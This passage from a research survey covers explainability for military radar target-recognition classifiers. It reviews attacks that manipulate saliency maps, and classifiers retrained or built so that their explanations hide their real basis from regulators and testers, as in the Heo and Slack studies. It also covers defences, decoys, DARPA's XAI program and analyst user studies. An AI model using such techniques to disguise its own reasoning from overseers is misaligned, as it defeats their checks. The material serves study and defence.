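Other attacks on radar classifiers affect explanations less consistently. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) examined maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. When a small change to the image caused a wrong label, the map often looked anomalous. For some container ships, the importance shifted from the ship to irrelevant background. But the maps of some fooled classifiers hardly changed, even though the attacks were not designed to keep them normal.

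An opponent could try to hide an attack from anyone who checks the classifier's explanation. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a 2018 attempt by Zhang and colleagues to do this by finding altered images whose explanations resembled those of ordinary images.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet made the explanation maps resemble whatever they chose. A picture of a dog got the map of a cat, and another picture got a map containing the words "this explanation was manipulated". They did this for six explanation methods, with 100 images for each. No label changed, so the classifier was as accurate on these images as before. The experiment shows only that the map can change while the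 label stays the same, but an attack that changes the label and preserves the map also depends on the two being able to change independently.

Dombrowski and colleagues also explained why gradient maps are so easy to move. Imagine the surface made up of all images that get the same score. The gradient at each image points straight out of this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For a slightly smoothed network, they proved that

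change in map ≤ *λ* · *d*

where *λ* is the sharpest bend nearby and *d* is the distance travelled along the surface.

This suggests replacing the network's abrupt switches with gradual ones when computing the map. In the two-pixel example, the smoothed map would divide the importance almost equally between *a* and *b*, and swapping their values would barely change it. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, this defence recovered the original maps. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but the researchers found this substantially harder.

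### Altered classifiers

Someone who controls the classifier can mislead its users about every image at once. Heo and colleagues imagine a developer who finds that a model is biased and, instead of fixing the bias, alters the model so that its explanations hide it from a regulator. A defence contractor could similarly hide from a military tester that a classifier relied on the ground around the vehicles.

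Heo and colleagues gave three well-known image classifiers further training to change their explanation maps. In one version, the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the border of every picture, wherever the object was. By their measure, this worked on 82 to 97% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. In another version, they swapped the maps for two objects, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same picture. The swap worked well on one network and partly on another, but failed on the third.

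They then checked whether the further training had changed what a network relied on or only what its maps showed. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original maps, an original network and an altered one lost accuracy in almost the same way. Removing pixels in the order given by the altered maps did less damage than removing them at random. The altered network was evidently still using the same parts of the picture, so its new maps were false.

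Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling test, so passing that test does not protect a method from this kind of manipulation. Heo and colleagues tried adding noise to the network's weights and concluded that detecting the alteration would not be simple. Their pixel-removal results suggest one way to do it, though, because a map that does worse than random is suspect. Comparing methods may also help. When they altered networks to produce false border maps in Grad-CAM, LRP was rarely affected, but when they targeted LRP, Grad-CAM was often affected too. Methods also disagree about unaltered networks, so a disagreement would only be a reason to investigate.

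Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found a similar weakness in methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME and SHAP send the model altered versions of the input, many of which look unlike any real data. A model can therefore be built to respond one way to real cases and another way to these altered inputs. Using data on criminal defendants, communities' crime rates and loan applicants, they built classifiers that based decisions only on race or gender. They report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case.

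The experiments used tabular data rather than images, but the weakness probably carries over to radar images, because a radar chip with patches blacked out also looks nothing like a real one. This matters for military buyers, who often need such methods because the classifier is proprietary. In that situation they also most need an explanation that the seller can't control.

*SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to foil the attack on LIME and SHAP. Explanations can also diverge without deliberate manipulation. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) found that the choice of distance measure between data points can change the explanations even when the classifiers perform about equally well. It recommends that developers report the choice.

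A tester can avoid part of the problem by using real images that differ in the relevant way. To check whether a classifier depends on grass, for example, the tester can photograph or scan the same vehicles on sand. Collecting these images costs much more than running LIME, but they contain no artificial patches that a model built to hide its dependence on grass could recognise.

### Defences against altered images

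One defence is to train the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* tested this on five networks, using MSTAR and a set of ship images. During training, the attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. Against attacks of that strength on MSTAR, the trained networks still classified about 70 to 90% of images correctly, and their accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. When the attacks were three times as strong, the protection almost completely failed. It also weakened against types of attack not used in training.

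The training also changed the maps. Some ordinary networks relied heavily on background or shadow even when they labelled the target correctly, while the trained networks' maps focused more on the target's strong reflections. The evidence is a handful of examples, but if it holds up, this kind of training could also reduce networks' reliance on grass in MSTAR images. These results don't show that the training would protect against an attached scatterer, which changes a few pixels a lot, because all the attacks changed pixels slightly across the image.

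Oveis, Giusti and colleagues build the explanation into the classifier in *XAI-Driven Resilient Image Classification in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2025). They replace softmax with expmax, which uses SHAP to assess whether the network relies on the target or on unrelated background. They tested it on aircraft in satellite images. Expmax should help when an attack makes the network rely on the background, but it would miss an attack that kept the SHAP importance on the target.

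A certified explanation comes with a mathematical guarantee that small changes to the image can't alter it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give such a guarantee for each pixel. Their software makes 100 copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and draws a map for every copy. It then records whether each pixel is among the most important, for example in the top half. If a statistical test shows that a pixel would get the same answer in more than 75% of noisy copies, the software certifies it as important or unimportant. Otherwise the pixel is left grey. The guarantee holds for any change to the image smaller than

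*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*τ*)

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *τ* is the required share of copies and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.15 and *τ* = 0.75, *R* is 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10.

The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 could alter every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by only about a fifteenth of one step on the usual 255-step scale, or a single value by about 25 steps. A scatterer that turned even one dark pixel bright would exceed the limit, so this certificate would not cover the attack that Ye and colleagues studied.

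Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five networks. RISE and LRP gave the best balance of stable maps, correct location and effect on the network's confidence. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients had almost no certifiable pixels at the input layer. At the last layer of one network, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had very high certification rates, but this was because they produced nearly the same uninformative grid for every image, so a map can be stable because it doesn't depend on the image. A classifier altered so that its maps highlight the border of every picture might also get a very high certification rate, since certification covers changes to the image and not to the model.

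### Decoys

A decoy is a false target, such as a dummy tank. It differs from the attacks above because the classifier may be working as intended. A good decoy has the features that the classifier uses to recognise a tank, so a faithful explanation will highlight those features. An operator who sees the turret and gun barrel highlighted may then become more confident that the decoy is a real tank.

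Other kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals, have the same problem. If a shorter barrel would have changed the label of a real tank, it would probably change the label of a good dummy too. Making the explanation more faithful doesn't help, because it would only describe more accurately why the classifier chose "tank", and the operator needs to know whether the object is a tank.

Gaps in an explanation map are weak evidence of a decoy. If a dummy has a convincing barrel but no proper tracks, a faithful map might highlight only the barrel, and an alert analyst might wonder why. But *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* found that SAR classifiers tend to use only a few of a real target's reflections, so maps of real targets normally have gaps too. Reference images might help more, because the analyst could compare details that the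 classifier ignored, provided the image is sharp enough to show the difference.

A stronger objection is that other sensors or the surroundings can expose a decoy. A dummy that looks right to a camera may have no warm engine, and a real tank usually leaves tracks and has supply vehicles nearby. This is true, but the decoy is then exposed by the extra evidence rather than by the explanation of the original label.

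Suppose, for illustration, that half of the tank-like objects in an area are decoys, and the classifier labels 95% of the tanks and 90% of the decoys "tank". An object with that label has a 51% chance of being real. If the saliency map highlights the turret equally often for both, seeing the highlight doesn't change that chance. Now suppose an infrared camera detects a warm engine in 80% of the tanks and 10% of the decoys, whatever the classifier's label. Detecting a warm engine raises the chance to 89%. The second sensor helps less if the opponent can fool it too. If the opponent heats the decoys so that 60% of them look warm, the same reading raises the chance only to 58%.

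Explanations can still help indirectly. If a system combines a camera with an infrared sensor, an explanation could show that the label "tank" came almost entirely from the camera. The operator would then have a specific reason to check the infrared image before accepting the label.

The defences against altered images offer little protection against decoys. A Bayesian network's uncertainty rises when an image is unlike the training data, but a good decoy resembles that data. Training a network to rely on a target's strongest reflections doesn't help if the decoy reproduces them, and a certificate would only guarantee that the map keeps highlighting the dummy's turret. Developers could add decoys to the training data as a separate class, which would let an explanation address why an object is a tank and not a dummy. But this requires images of the decoys the opponent uses, and a new design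 might again pass as a tank.

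## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

Most researchers who built explanations for radar and radio classifiers did not test them on users. DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, required such tests, and about 12,700 people took part. However, few of the tasks resembled target recognition, and most participants worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks.

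### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) invited research teams to build systems that explain their outputs to end users, people who depend on a system but did not build it. One of its examples was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm recommended investigating some activity. DARPA wanted models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations well, and a psychological account of what makes an explanation effective.

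In the announcement, DARPA suggested several ways to make a model easier to explain. Researchers could alter a neural network so that it learned features people recognise, or train a second network to describe what the first was doing. They could replace the network with a more structured model, such as a list of if-then rules. Or they could leave the model unchanged, observe how its outputs varied with its inputs, and fit a simpler model to what they observed, as LIME does.

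DARPA chose two problem areas for the program, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, which includes automatic target recognition (ATR), algorithms pick out items from large collections of images, video and other data. An analyst has to discard the false alarms and notice when the algorithm has become less accurate because the data have changed. In autonomy, an operator has to decide when to use a drone or other self-directed system, often in conditions its designers did not plan for.

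Gunning and Aha list the 11 teams that built systems and the test problems they were using by 2019. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology.

| Team | Data analysis | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Questions about photographs, satellite images | Driving, StarCraft II |
| Charles River Analytics | Pedestrians, human activities | Atari games, StarCraft II |
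| UCLA | Events on a network of video cameras | Household robots, driving |
| Oregon State | | Strategy games |
| PARC | | Simulated drones |
| Carnegie Mellon | | Games, driving, service robots |
| SRI | Questions about photographs and films | |
| Raytheon BBN | Questions about images and video | |
| UT Dallas | Activities in cooking and laboratory videos | |
| Texas A&M | Social media, news, photographs | |
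| Rutgers | Images, text, film events | |

The closest match to ATR was Berkeley's plan to use xView, a set of satellite images with labelled vehicles, buildings and other objects. No team listed SAR, sonar, infrared or radio data.

### How the evaluation worked

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the program for the government and, with IHMC's help, wrote a framework that each team used to design its first experiments. In the framework's four conditions, participants used the new system with full, partial or no explanations, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing the new system without explanations to the standard one shows whether changing the model helped or hurt users.

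The teams had to measure several things that researchers often lump together:

- satisfaction, which is how complete and useful people find an explanation
- the user's mental model, which is how well he or she understands the system and can predict what it will do
- task performance, which is success at the job the system is supposed to support
- appropriate trust, which is knowing when to rely on the system and when not to

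The program tested explanations with people much more than most of the field did. Suh and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI included such tests. But each team in the program chose its own first test problem, so the results of those experiments can't show whether, say, Berkeley's explanations were better than SRI's.

The psychological work produced less than DARPA had requested. In its announcement, DARPA asked for a computational model that developers could use to predict how effective an explanation would be before running an experiment. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019 listed a theoretical model instead.

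### Do accurate models have to be harder to explain?

In its announcement of the program, DARPA described "an inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. It said deep learning was often the most accurate method and the least explainable, and decision trees the reverse. A decision tree labels an object through a series of simple tests, such as whether a vehicle is longer than six metres, so a person can follow the steps that led to the label. DARPA planned to fund techniques at different points between these extremes and let future developers choose among them.

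Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that more explainable models must be less accurate. She points out that the graph of accuracy against explainability in DARPA's announcement was not based on data. She also argues that such smooth trade-offs are unusual when a model's inputs are meaningful features, and that a readable model sometimes ends up more accurate. She thinks belief in the trade-off has led many researchers not to try building readable models.

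She is right about the graph, which Gunning and Aha call notional. Her argument applies less directly to target recognition, because a pixel in a radar image is not a meaningful feature the way a person's age is. DARPA did fund some attempts at readable models, including UT Dallas's work on decision trees and related methods.

The program never really settled whether more explainable models have to be less accurate. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide deck by program manager Turek, still shows the notional graph of that trade-off, with the program's own techniques added, but it also reports that explanation methods can raise accuracy. Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique, compares the evidence behind a label with the evidence the classifier used for that label in training, and can correct the label. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9%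 on aircraft. Turek considers it particularly useful for very similar classes, such as variants of the same aircraft.

On aircraft, this removed about one error in nine without involving a user. It doesn't refute the trade-off, because the underlying network is as hard to follow as before. Wong and McPherson's concept bottleneck for radio signals tests the trade-off more directly, because it forces the classifier to use a few named properties. It lost no accuracy on simulated signals.

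### What the user studies found

Of the program's 12,700 participants, about 10,800 did their experiments unsupervised and 1,900 had a researcher guiding them in person or by video call. The split was partly planned, as the program's announcement had proposed frequent tests on Mechanical Turk, perhaps monthly, and more intensive experiments once a year.

Turek reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

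If explanations help most when the AI is wrong, they could be very useful in target recognition. But Turek presents this finding in his slides without giving the numbers of right and wrong outputs people accepted. The finding also fits poorly with Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment, in which richer displays did not help people reject wrong advice. The difference may come from the task or the kind of explanation, so a developer can't assume that a new system will show the same pattern as DARPA's program.

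Researchers at Oregon State University explained a game-playing agent to people using saliency maps and bars showing the rewards the agent expected. Only people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. However, using both required disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations the people who saw both were worse than everyone else at predicting the agent's next move.

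Understanding a system does not guarantee better decisions, because a user who can predict its answer still has to judge whether that answer is right. Researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how a classifier detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). According to Turek, the radiologists were better at predicting the classifier's answer than the patient's condition.

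Turek divides the participants by whether researchers supervised them, not by occupation, so his totals don't show how many were military operators. The participants identified in the studies described here were Mechanical Turk workers, radiologists and StarCraft players. Gunning and Aha wrote in 2019 that drone operators and analysts would evaluate PARC's system. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) review the program's successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, but three of the four authors worked for DARPA or the Naval Research Laboratory, so this isn't an outside assessment.

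Few of the program's tasks involved deciding whether a label was correct. Charles River Analytics ran a fairly similar task, in which 22 people classified pedestrians with the help of an explanation interface. The interface raised their trust, but that doesn't show that they made better decisions.

### Searching an archive with saliency maps

In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues tested saliency maps on a task that resembles some intelligence work. The user has one picture of an object and wants to find others of the same kind of object in a large archive. The software ranks the archive by similarity to the picture. The user marks some results as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from these marks and ranks the archive again.

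Without an explanation, the user can't see why a result ranked highly. A photograph of a fork might appear because of the fork or because of the tablecloth. The saliency maps in this experiment work like occlusion, but measure similarity instead of a class score. The software describes each image as a list of numbers and calculates the distance *D* between the list for the query and the list for the result. It then covers a patch of the result and calculates the new distance *D*′:

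importance of patch = max(0, *D*′ − *D*)

If covering the fork increases the distance from 3.0 to 3.8, the fork gets an importance of 0.8. If covering the tablecloth reduces the distance to 2.9, the tablecloth gets 0. Where patches overlap, the software averages their values. A user who sees that the map highlights the tablecloth can choose not to mark the result as relevant, even if it contains a fork.

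The archive held about 123,000 everyday photographs. Each of 476 Mechanical Turk workers searched it twice, once with maps and once without, in random order and for a different type of object each time. In each search, they had to find at least 12 more examples of the object. The main measure was how many images containing the object they had found by the end.

Overall the maps made little difference. Vasu and colleagues then split the 24 object types in half by how cluttered their scenes were, and separately by size. Six types, including forks and books, were both small and in cluttered scenes. The table gives averages per search, and the rate per minute is calculated from the other figures.

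| | Cluttered, no maps | Cluttered, maps | Small, no maps | Small, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images found | 17.7 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Results marked | 37.9 | 39.6 | 31.2 | 32.9 |
| Time in seconds | 441 | 589 | 491 | 626 |
| Images found per minute | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Vasu and colleagues reported a gain of 6.5% for cluttered scenes and 3.9% for small objects. Nearly all of it came from small objects in clutter, of which people found about 9% more. The gain was 1% for large objects in clutter, and there was none in uncluttered scenes.

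Even the 6.5% gain is uncertain. If the maps had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5%, but Vasu and colleagues set their limit at 10%. They also chose the types of object after a pilot study suggested that maps helped more in busy images, so the gain might be smaller for other objects.

The maps also slowed people down by about a third in cluttered scenes, so people found roughly 20% fewer images per minute with maps than without. The maps helped people find 1.2 more images, but the searches took two and a half minutes longer. At their average rate, people without maps would have found about six more images in that extra time. Their rate would probably have dropped as they ran out of easy finds, but it would have had to drop a lot for the maps to add more images than the extra time would have.

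Vasu and colleagues expected the maps to help people give the software better feedback. In cluttered scenes, people found 0.48 images per marked result when they had the maps and 0.47 when they didn't. So the small gain could have come simply from people marking more results.

Participants were fairly positive about the maps. Of those surveyed, 83% agreed that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks", and 62% agreed that the maps made it easier to use. But 58% agreed that they would prefer to do the task with maps, and 60% that they would prefer to do it without them. Questionnaire respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is a good reason to distrust the other ratings too.

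### Choosing between two drones

PARC, a research company in Palo Alto, built COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) with several partners, including the Army Cyber Institute. COGLE explains the plans of simulated drones that deliver supplies to field units in the mountains. In the user study, participants compared two AI-controlled drones and picked the better one for a mission. Both drones had weaknesses, and the risks depended on the terrain, the flight plan and the mission's goals.

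Written explanations described the advantages of a drone's plan and why the better drone could carry it out. Visual explanations marked obstacles that the participant might have missed. Participants saw both kinds only after they had made their choice, so the explanations could only help them choose better on later missions.

The PARC team measured how well participants identified the better drone and found that the explanations had a small effect. The explanations didn't teach people to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

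An operator checking a target label would need the explanation before deciding. The PARC team also described a version of the task in which users would get explanations in advance to help them decide when to trust the system. Testing explanations of target labels would be harder in one respect, because the study's explanations identified the drone that really was better, whereas an explanation of a target label gives reasons for the label even when it is wrong.

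### What went wrong

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is a frank account from inside the program by the Charles River Analytics team. The team began with an agent that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. The team wanted to produce counterfactuals, for example that the agent would have kept going straight if an enemy had not been there.

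The counterfactuals made no sense, and after much debugging the team began to suspect that the problem was in the agent, not the explanation software. They removed some of the enemies, moved the player to another part of the board, or marked parts of the board as already visited. Each time, the agent's score fell sharply. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for choosing between them, so there was no reasoning for the software to explain.

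A radar classifier that has memorised the grass around each vehicle has a similar fault. In this case developers did find a real problem through the failed explanations, but only after looking in the wrong place for a long time. An operator with one image and a few seconds could not have found it.

Training on more varied situations helped agents handle new ones. In the game CoinRun, agents trained on 10,000 levels could handle 80 or 90% of new levels, depending on the learning method.

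The team also overestimated how much a user can learn in an hour, which was about how long participants had with the explanations. Their first experiment with StarCraft II, a strategy game, needed such a capable AI that they could not explain its behaviour to non-experts in that time. For the final study, they paired players with an AI in a small custom game. Each player defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to the AI, which did well in some situations and badly in others. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and firm, often mistaken ideas about how game AIs behave.

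After seeing the explanations, players understood better when the AI would do well, and they scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. This is some of the program's best evidence that explanations can produce appropriate reliance, because players benefited only if they used the AI at the right times. However, the players studied replays of earlier games, a form of after-action review. Researchers planned to develop such reviews further in Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, starting with simulated battles. The designers of the StarCraft II study had also made sure the AI's strengths and weaknesses affected the outcome. An image analyst, by contrast, may never find out which labels were wrong, and the errors may follow no pattern that a person could learn.

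Druce and colleagues largely blame brittle models, the difficulty of choosing which counterfactuals to show, and users' misconceptions. Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, developers should use readable models rather than explain opaque ones after the fact. The Amidar agent gives her some support, since readable rules would have exposed its memorised moves much sooner. But nobody in the program showed that such rules could play the game as well as the agent did.

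### The toolkit that remained

DARPA paid for a one-year follow-on in which Kitware, a software company from the Berkeley team, built the first version of the free, open-source Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit's package for saliency maps, which includes occlusion, RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors and the similarity maps from the image-retrieval study. All of these methods work on proprietary software.

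Hu and colleagues imagine two detectors that find aircraft in overhead images. One uses wings and engines, and the other uses a spurious cue, the shadow of a particular aircraft. Both might score equally well in testing, but a saliency map might expose the difference. The example is favourable to saliency maps, because a shadow is much easier to notice on a map than the brightness of the grass in MSTAR.

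Hu and colleagues drew maps of where two detectors trained on drone images focused. One focused on pedestrians' heads and feet, and the other on their torsos. The researchers did not test which focus works better in new places, and they leave open whether a map's quality indicates how well a model will generalise.

XAITK then became part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of testing tools from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which tests how well models perform on altered images. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* shows testers how to run XAITK inside checkmaite, a program that combines several JATIC tools. According to the tutorial, a reasonable map of a single image can take 1,000 or more model runs. At that rate, mapping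 the 2,425 MSTAR test chips would take over 2.4 million runs.

There is less evidence of how testers have used XAITK. The JATIC work presented in Kitware's *NAML 2026* is the robustness toolkit, which changes the input and runs the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Kitware still offers XAITK for defence testing in *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*, but neither page names a military system that testers examined with it or a fault that they found.

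CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) separates testing an AI model from testing whether a system helps people make decisions. JATIC's tools test models, and Hu and colleagues list data scientists, researchers and machine-learning practitioners as the main users of their package. DARPA had set out to help the analyst who receives the model's label, and an analyst would need evidence from tests of whether the system helps people make decisions.

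## Reference images and counterfactuals in identifying armoured vehicles

An analyst may have to decide whether a tracked vehicle in a radar image is a T-72 (a tank with a long gun) or a BMP-2 (a lighter troop carrier with a thin cannon). A saliency map could highlight the turret for either label. Reference images and counterfactuals are meant to help with this choice. In the experiment closest to this task, people did much better with suggested labels, but it's far less clear that the pictures helped.

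### Nearest stored cases

Software can find similar stored images by comparing lists of numbers, as in Vasu and colleagues' archive search. Here the numbers are the features, often several hundred of them, that the classifier calculates just before its raw scores. If *h*(*x*) is the list for image *x*, the distance between a new image and a stored image *x*ᵢ is

*d*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*ᵢ)‖ = √Σⱼ (*h*ⱼ(*x*) − *h*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ))²

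The software calculates this distance for every stored image and shows the analyst the closest few with their known labels.

Take an invented network with only two features, which gives a new radar chip the values (6, 4).

| Stored image | Features | Distance from the new chip |
|---|---|---|
| T-72, first image | (7, 4) | 1 |
| T-72, second image | (6, 6) | 2 |
| BMP-2, first image | (3, 4) | 3 |
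| BMP-2, second image | (2, 1) | 5 |

Suppose an analyst asks for the three reference images nearest to a new radar image and gets two T-72s and a BMP-2. These results show which images the network treats as similar but not why. The T-72s could have matched because of their guns or because they stood on similar grass. A vehicle's radar echo also changes with the side that faces the radar, so the nearest image may show a different vehicle from the same side. If the reference set has no images of the new vehicle's type, the software still returns three images, all of other types.

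### Learned prototypes

A prototype network learns a few typical points for each class by moving images of that class towards its prototypes and away from the others. In the simplest version, a new image gets the label of the nearest prototype. For example, if an image is 2 units from the T-72 prototype and 4 units from the BMP-2 prototype, the network labels it "T-72".

A prototype is a list of numbers, so designers often link each prototype to the closest training image so that they have a picture to show. Some networks compare parts of images instead of whole images, and their displays might pair the gun in the new image with the gun in a stored one.

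A prototype model labels an image by comparing it with prototypes, whereas software that shows the nearest stored cases usually looks them up after a separate calculation has produced the label. Prototypes are more faithful explanations in that respect, but the distances between the image and the prototypes still depend on features that an analyst can't read. As in Wong and McPherson's concept bottleneck for radio signals, most of the processing happens before the part a person can follow.

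### The smallest change that flips the label

A counterfactual for the new chip is the most similar image that the network would label "BMP-2":

*x*′ = the image that minimises ‖*x*′ − *x*‖, subject to *f*(*x*′) = "BMP-2"

Software usually finds an approximate answer. It starts with the original image and adjusts it step by step to reduce

loss(*f*(*x*′), "BMP-2") + *λ*‖*x*′ − *x*‖

The first term is large when the network gives "BMP-2" a low score. The second grows as the image becomes more different from the original, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

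In the example, an image whose first feature is 5 is equally far from both prototypes. The new chip's first feature is 6, so lowering it by slightly more than 1 changes the label. Suppose shortening the visible gun barrel by a metre lowers this feature by 1. The counterfactual is then the same vehicle with a barrel a little over a metre shorter. The analyst can then measure the barrel or its shadow and judge whether the image is sharp enough to trust a difference of one metre.

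The same formula also describes how to make an adversarial input. If the search can alter any pixel, the smallest change that flips the label is often a faint pattern spread across the whole image rather than a recognisable change such as a shorter barrel. Developers therefore restrict the search, for example to the output of a network trained to generate realistic images. The result looks more plausible but may leave out the real reason for the label. If the classifier depends on the brightness of the grass but the search can alter only the vehicle, the analyst will see a change to the vehicle.

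### Radar images that no vehicle could produce

Shortening a gun barrel in a photograph mainly changes the pixels that show the barrel. In a SAR image, the effects are spread more widely. The barrel reflects some energy straight back to the radar, and some may bounce between the barrel and the hull first, which can produce bright dots elsewhere. The barrel also casts a shadow. Shortening a real barrel would change all of these together, in a way that depends on the radar's viewing angle.

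A search that creates counterfactuals by adjusting pixels can produce images that no radar would record. It could erase the gun barrel's echo but leave its shadow, or add a bright dot where the vehicle has no surface that could reflect the beam. Each pixel also combines many small echoes, which strengthen or cancel one another depending on their phase. The search usually works on brightness alone, so it can't keep the phases consistent.

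The edited image may therefore not correspond to any possible vehicle. A developer might still learn something from it, because the network would label it "BMP-2". But it would not give an analyst a feature to look for on the ground, and the analyst might not notice the problem, since few people know what a T-72 with a shorter gun looks like on radar.

A safer method is to shorten the barrel in a 3D model of the vehicle, simulate the new radar image and run the classifier on it. The vehicle is then at least physically possible. However, this method can test only changes that someone has modelled, and the simulated ground may be unrealistic.

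### An experiment with thirty people

Zelnio and Fendley (2018), in *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design*, studied how image analysts classify targets and used the results to design a decision aid for optical and SAR images. The aid made people more accurate and more confident, but it didn't save time. People trusted it more on optical images, although their aided answers were more accurate on SAR images. This may be because people can check the aid's suggestion against an optical image but need the suggestion more with a SAR image.

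In another experiment, Zelnio and Fendley added infrared images and varied what the aid displayed. Thirty people from a college community had to identify the vehicle in each image as a T-72, a BMP-2 or a BTR-70 (a wheeled troop carrier), or say that there was no target. They worked with no aid or with one of four aids, which showed different combinations of one or two suggested labels, confidence scores and reference images.

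Without an aid, people were right 63.7% of the time. All four aids improved accuracy, with little difference between them. Accuracy was 80.7% with one label plus reference images and highest, at 86.5%, with two labels and no images. This doesn't prove that images are useless, because the two displays also differ in the number of labels.

A second label could help by making the correct answer more likely to appear on the screen. If a classifier's first choice is right on 80 images in 100 and its second choice is right on another 12, showing both puts the correct answer on the screen 92 times instead of 80. People still have to choose between the two, but that is easier than choosing among four, particularly if one of the two labels clearly doesn't fit.

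People trusted the aids with reference images more and were more confident when using them, but their accuracy was much the same with and without the images. The extra trust could still matter if analysts would otherwise ignore a good aid. However, a unit that chose its display by asking analysts which one they trusted would probably choose the one with images, even though the added trust wasn't a sign of better decisions.

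The aids also slowed people down, from an average of 4.9 seconds per image without an aid to 8.7 seconds with the fullest one, an increase of 78%. At those speeds, a person labels about 12 images a minute unaided, 7.8 of them correctly. With the fullest aid, the same person labels only 6.9 images a minute, so even perfect accuracy would produce fewer correct labels.

But that is the wrong measure when mistakes have serious consequences. Without aid, the person would also produce more than four wrong labels a minute, compared with about one with the fullest aid, assuming its accuracy was within the range given above. The extra four seconds are worthwhile for someone who nominates targets, but may not be for someone who has to skim thousands of images to find the few that need a closer look.

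### What the thirty people can't show

College volunteers have much more to gain from a suggested label than trained analysts do. An analyst who already identifies 85% of these vehicles correctly could gain little from the labels and might lose accuracy by following wrong ones. Trained analysts may benefit more than volunteers from a reference image, however, because they know which details distinguish a T-72 from a BMP-2.

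How impressive the gain is depends on the aid's own accuracy. If its first choice were right 90% of the time, people could have beaten all the results above by always accepting it. At only 75%, people and software together would have done better than either alone, which would be a much stronger argument for keeping a person involved.

The experiment also used ordinary reference images, rather than images chosen through a model's own comparison. In the T-72 example, the software picks stored images because the network gave them similar features. Ordinary reference images of a T-72 would be the same whether the classifier had used the gun, the turret or the grass. The experiment is therefore good evidence about putting reference pictures next to a label, but it provides little evidence about whether people benefit from seeing which cases the classifier treated as similar.

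### Anchoring on the suggested label

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one is given. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an answer and overlook evidence against it. The two can reinforce each other in image interpretation. An analyst who sees "T-72" on the screen starts from that label, then takes a bright streak for the gun barrel. On a clear photograph, the analyst may notice the mistake. But a SAR image is a cluster of dots, and an analyst comparing it with a reference T-72 can easily find a few that match.

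In Zelnio and Fendley's three-sensor experiment, 63% of the wrong answers on SAR images showed anchoring on the aid. This percentage counts only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure overreliance, which would require the share of the aid's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

A high share of anchored errors can mean that an aid is misleading people, or that it has removed most of their other errors. Suppose an aid is right on 85 of 100 SAR images. A person who always follows it makes 15 mistakes, all of which involve anchoring. A person who ignores the aid and makes 36 mistakes has an anchoring rate of zero, and so looks much less biased despite being much less accurate. To tell whether the aid is misleading people, we need to know what they would have answered without it.

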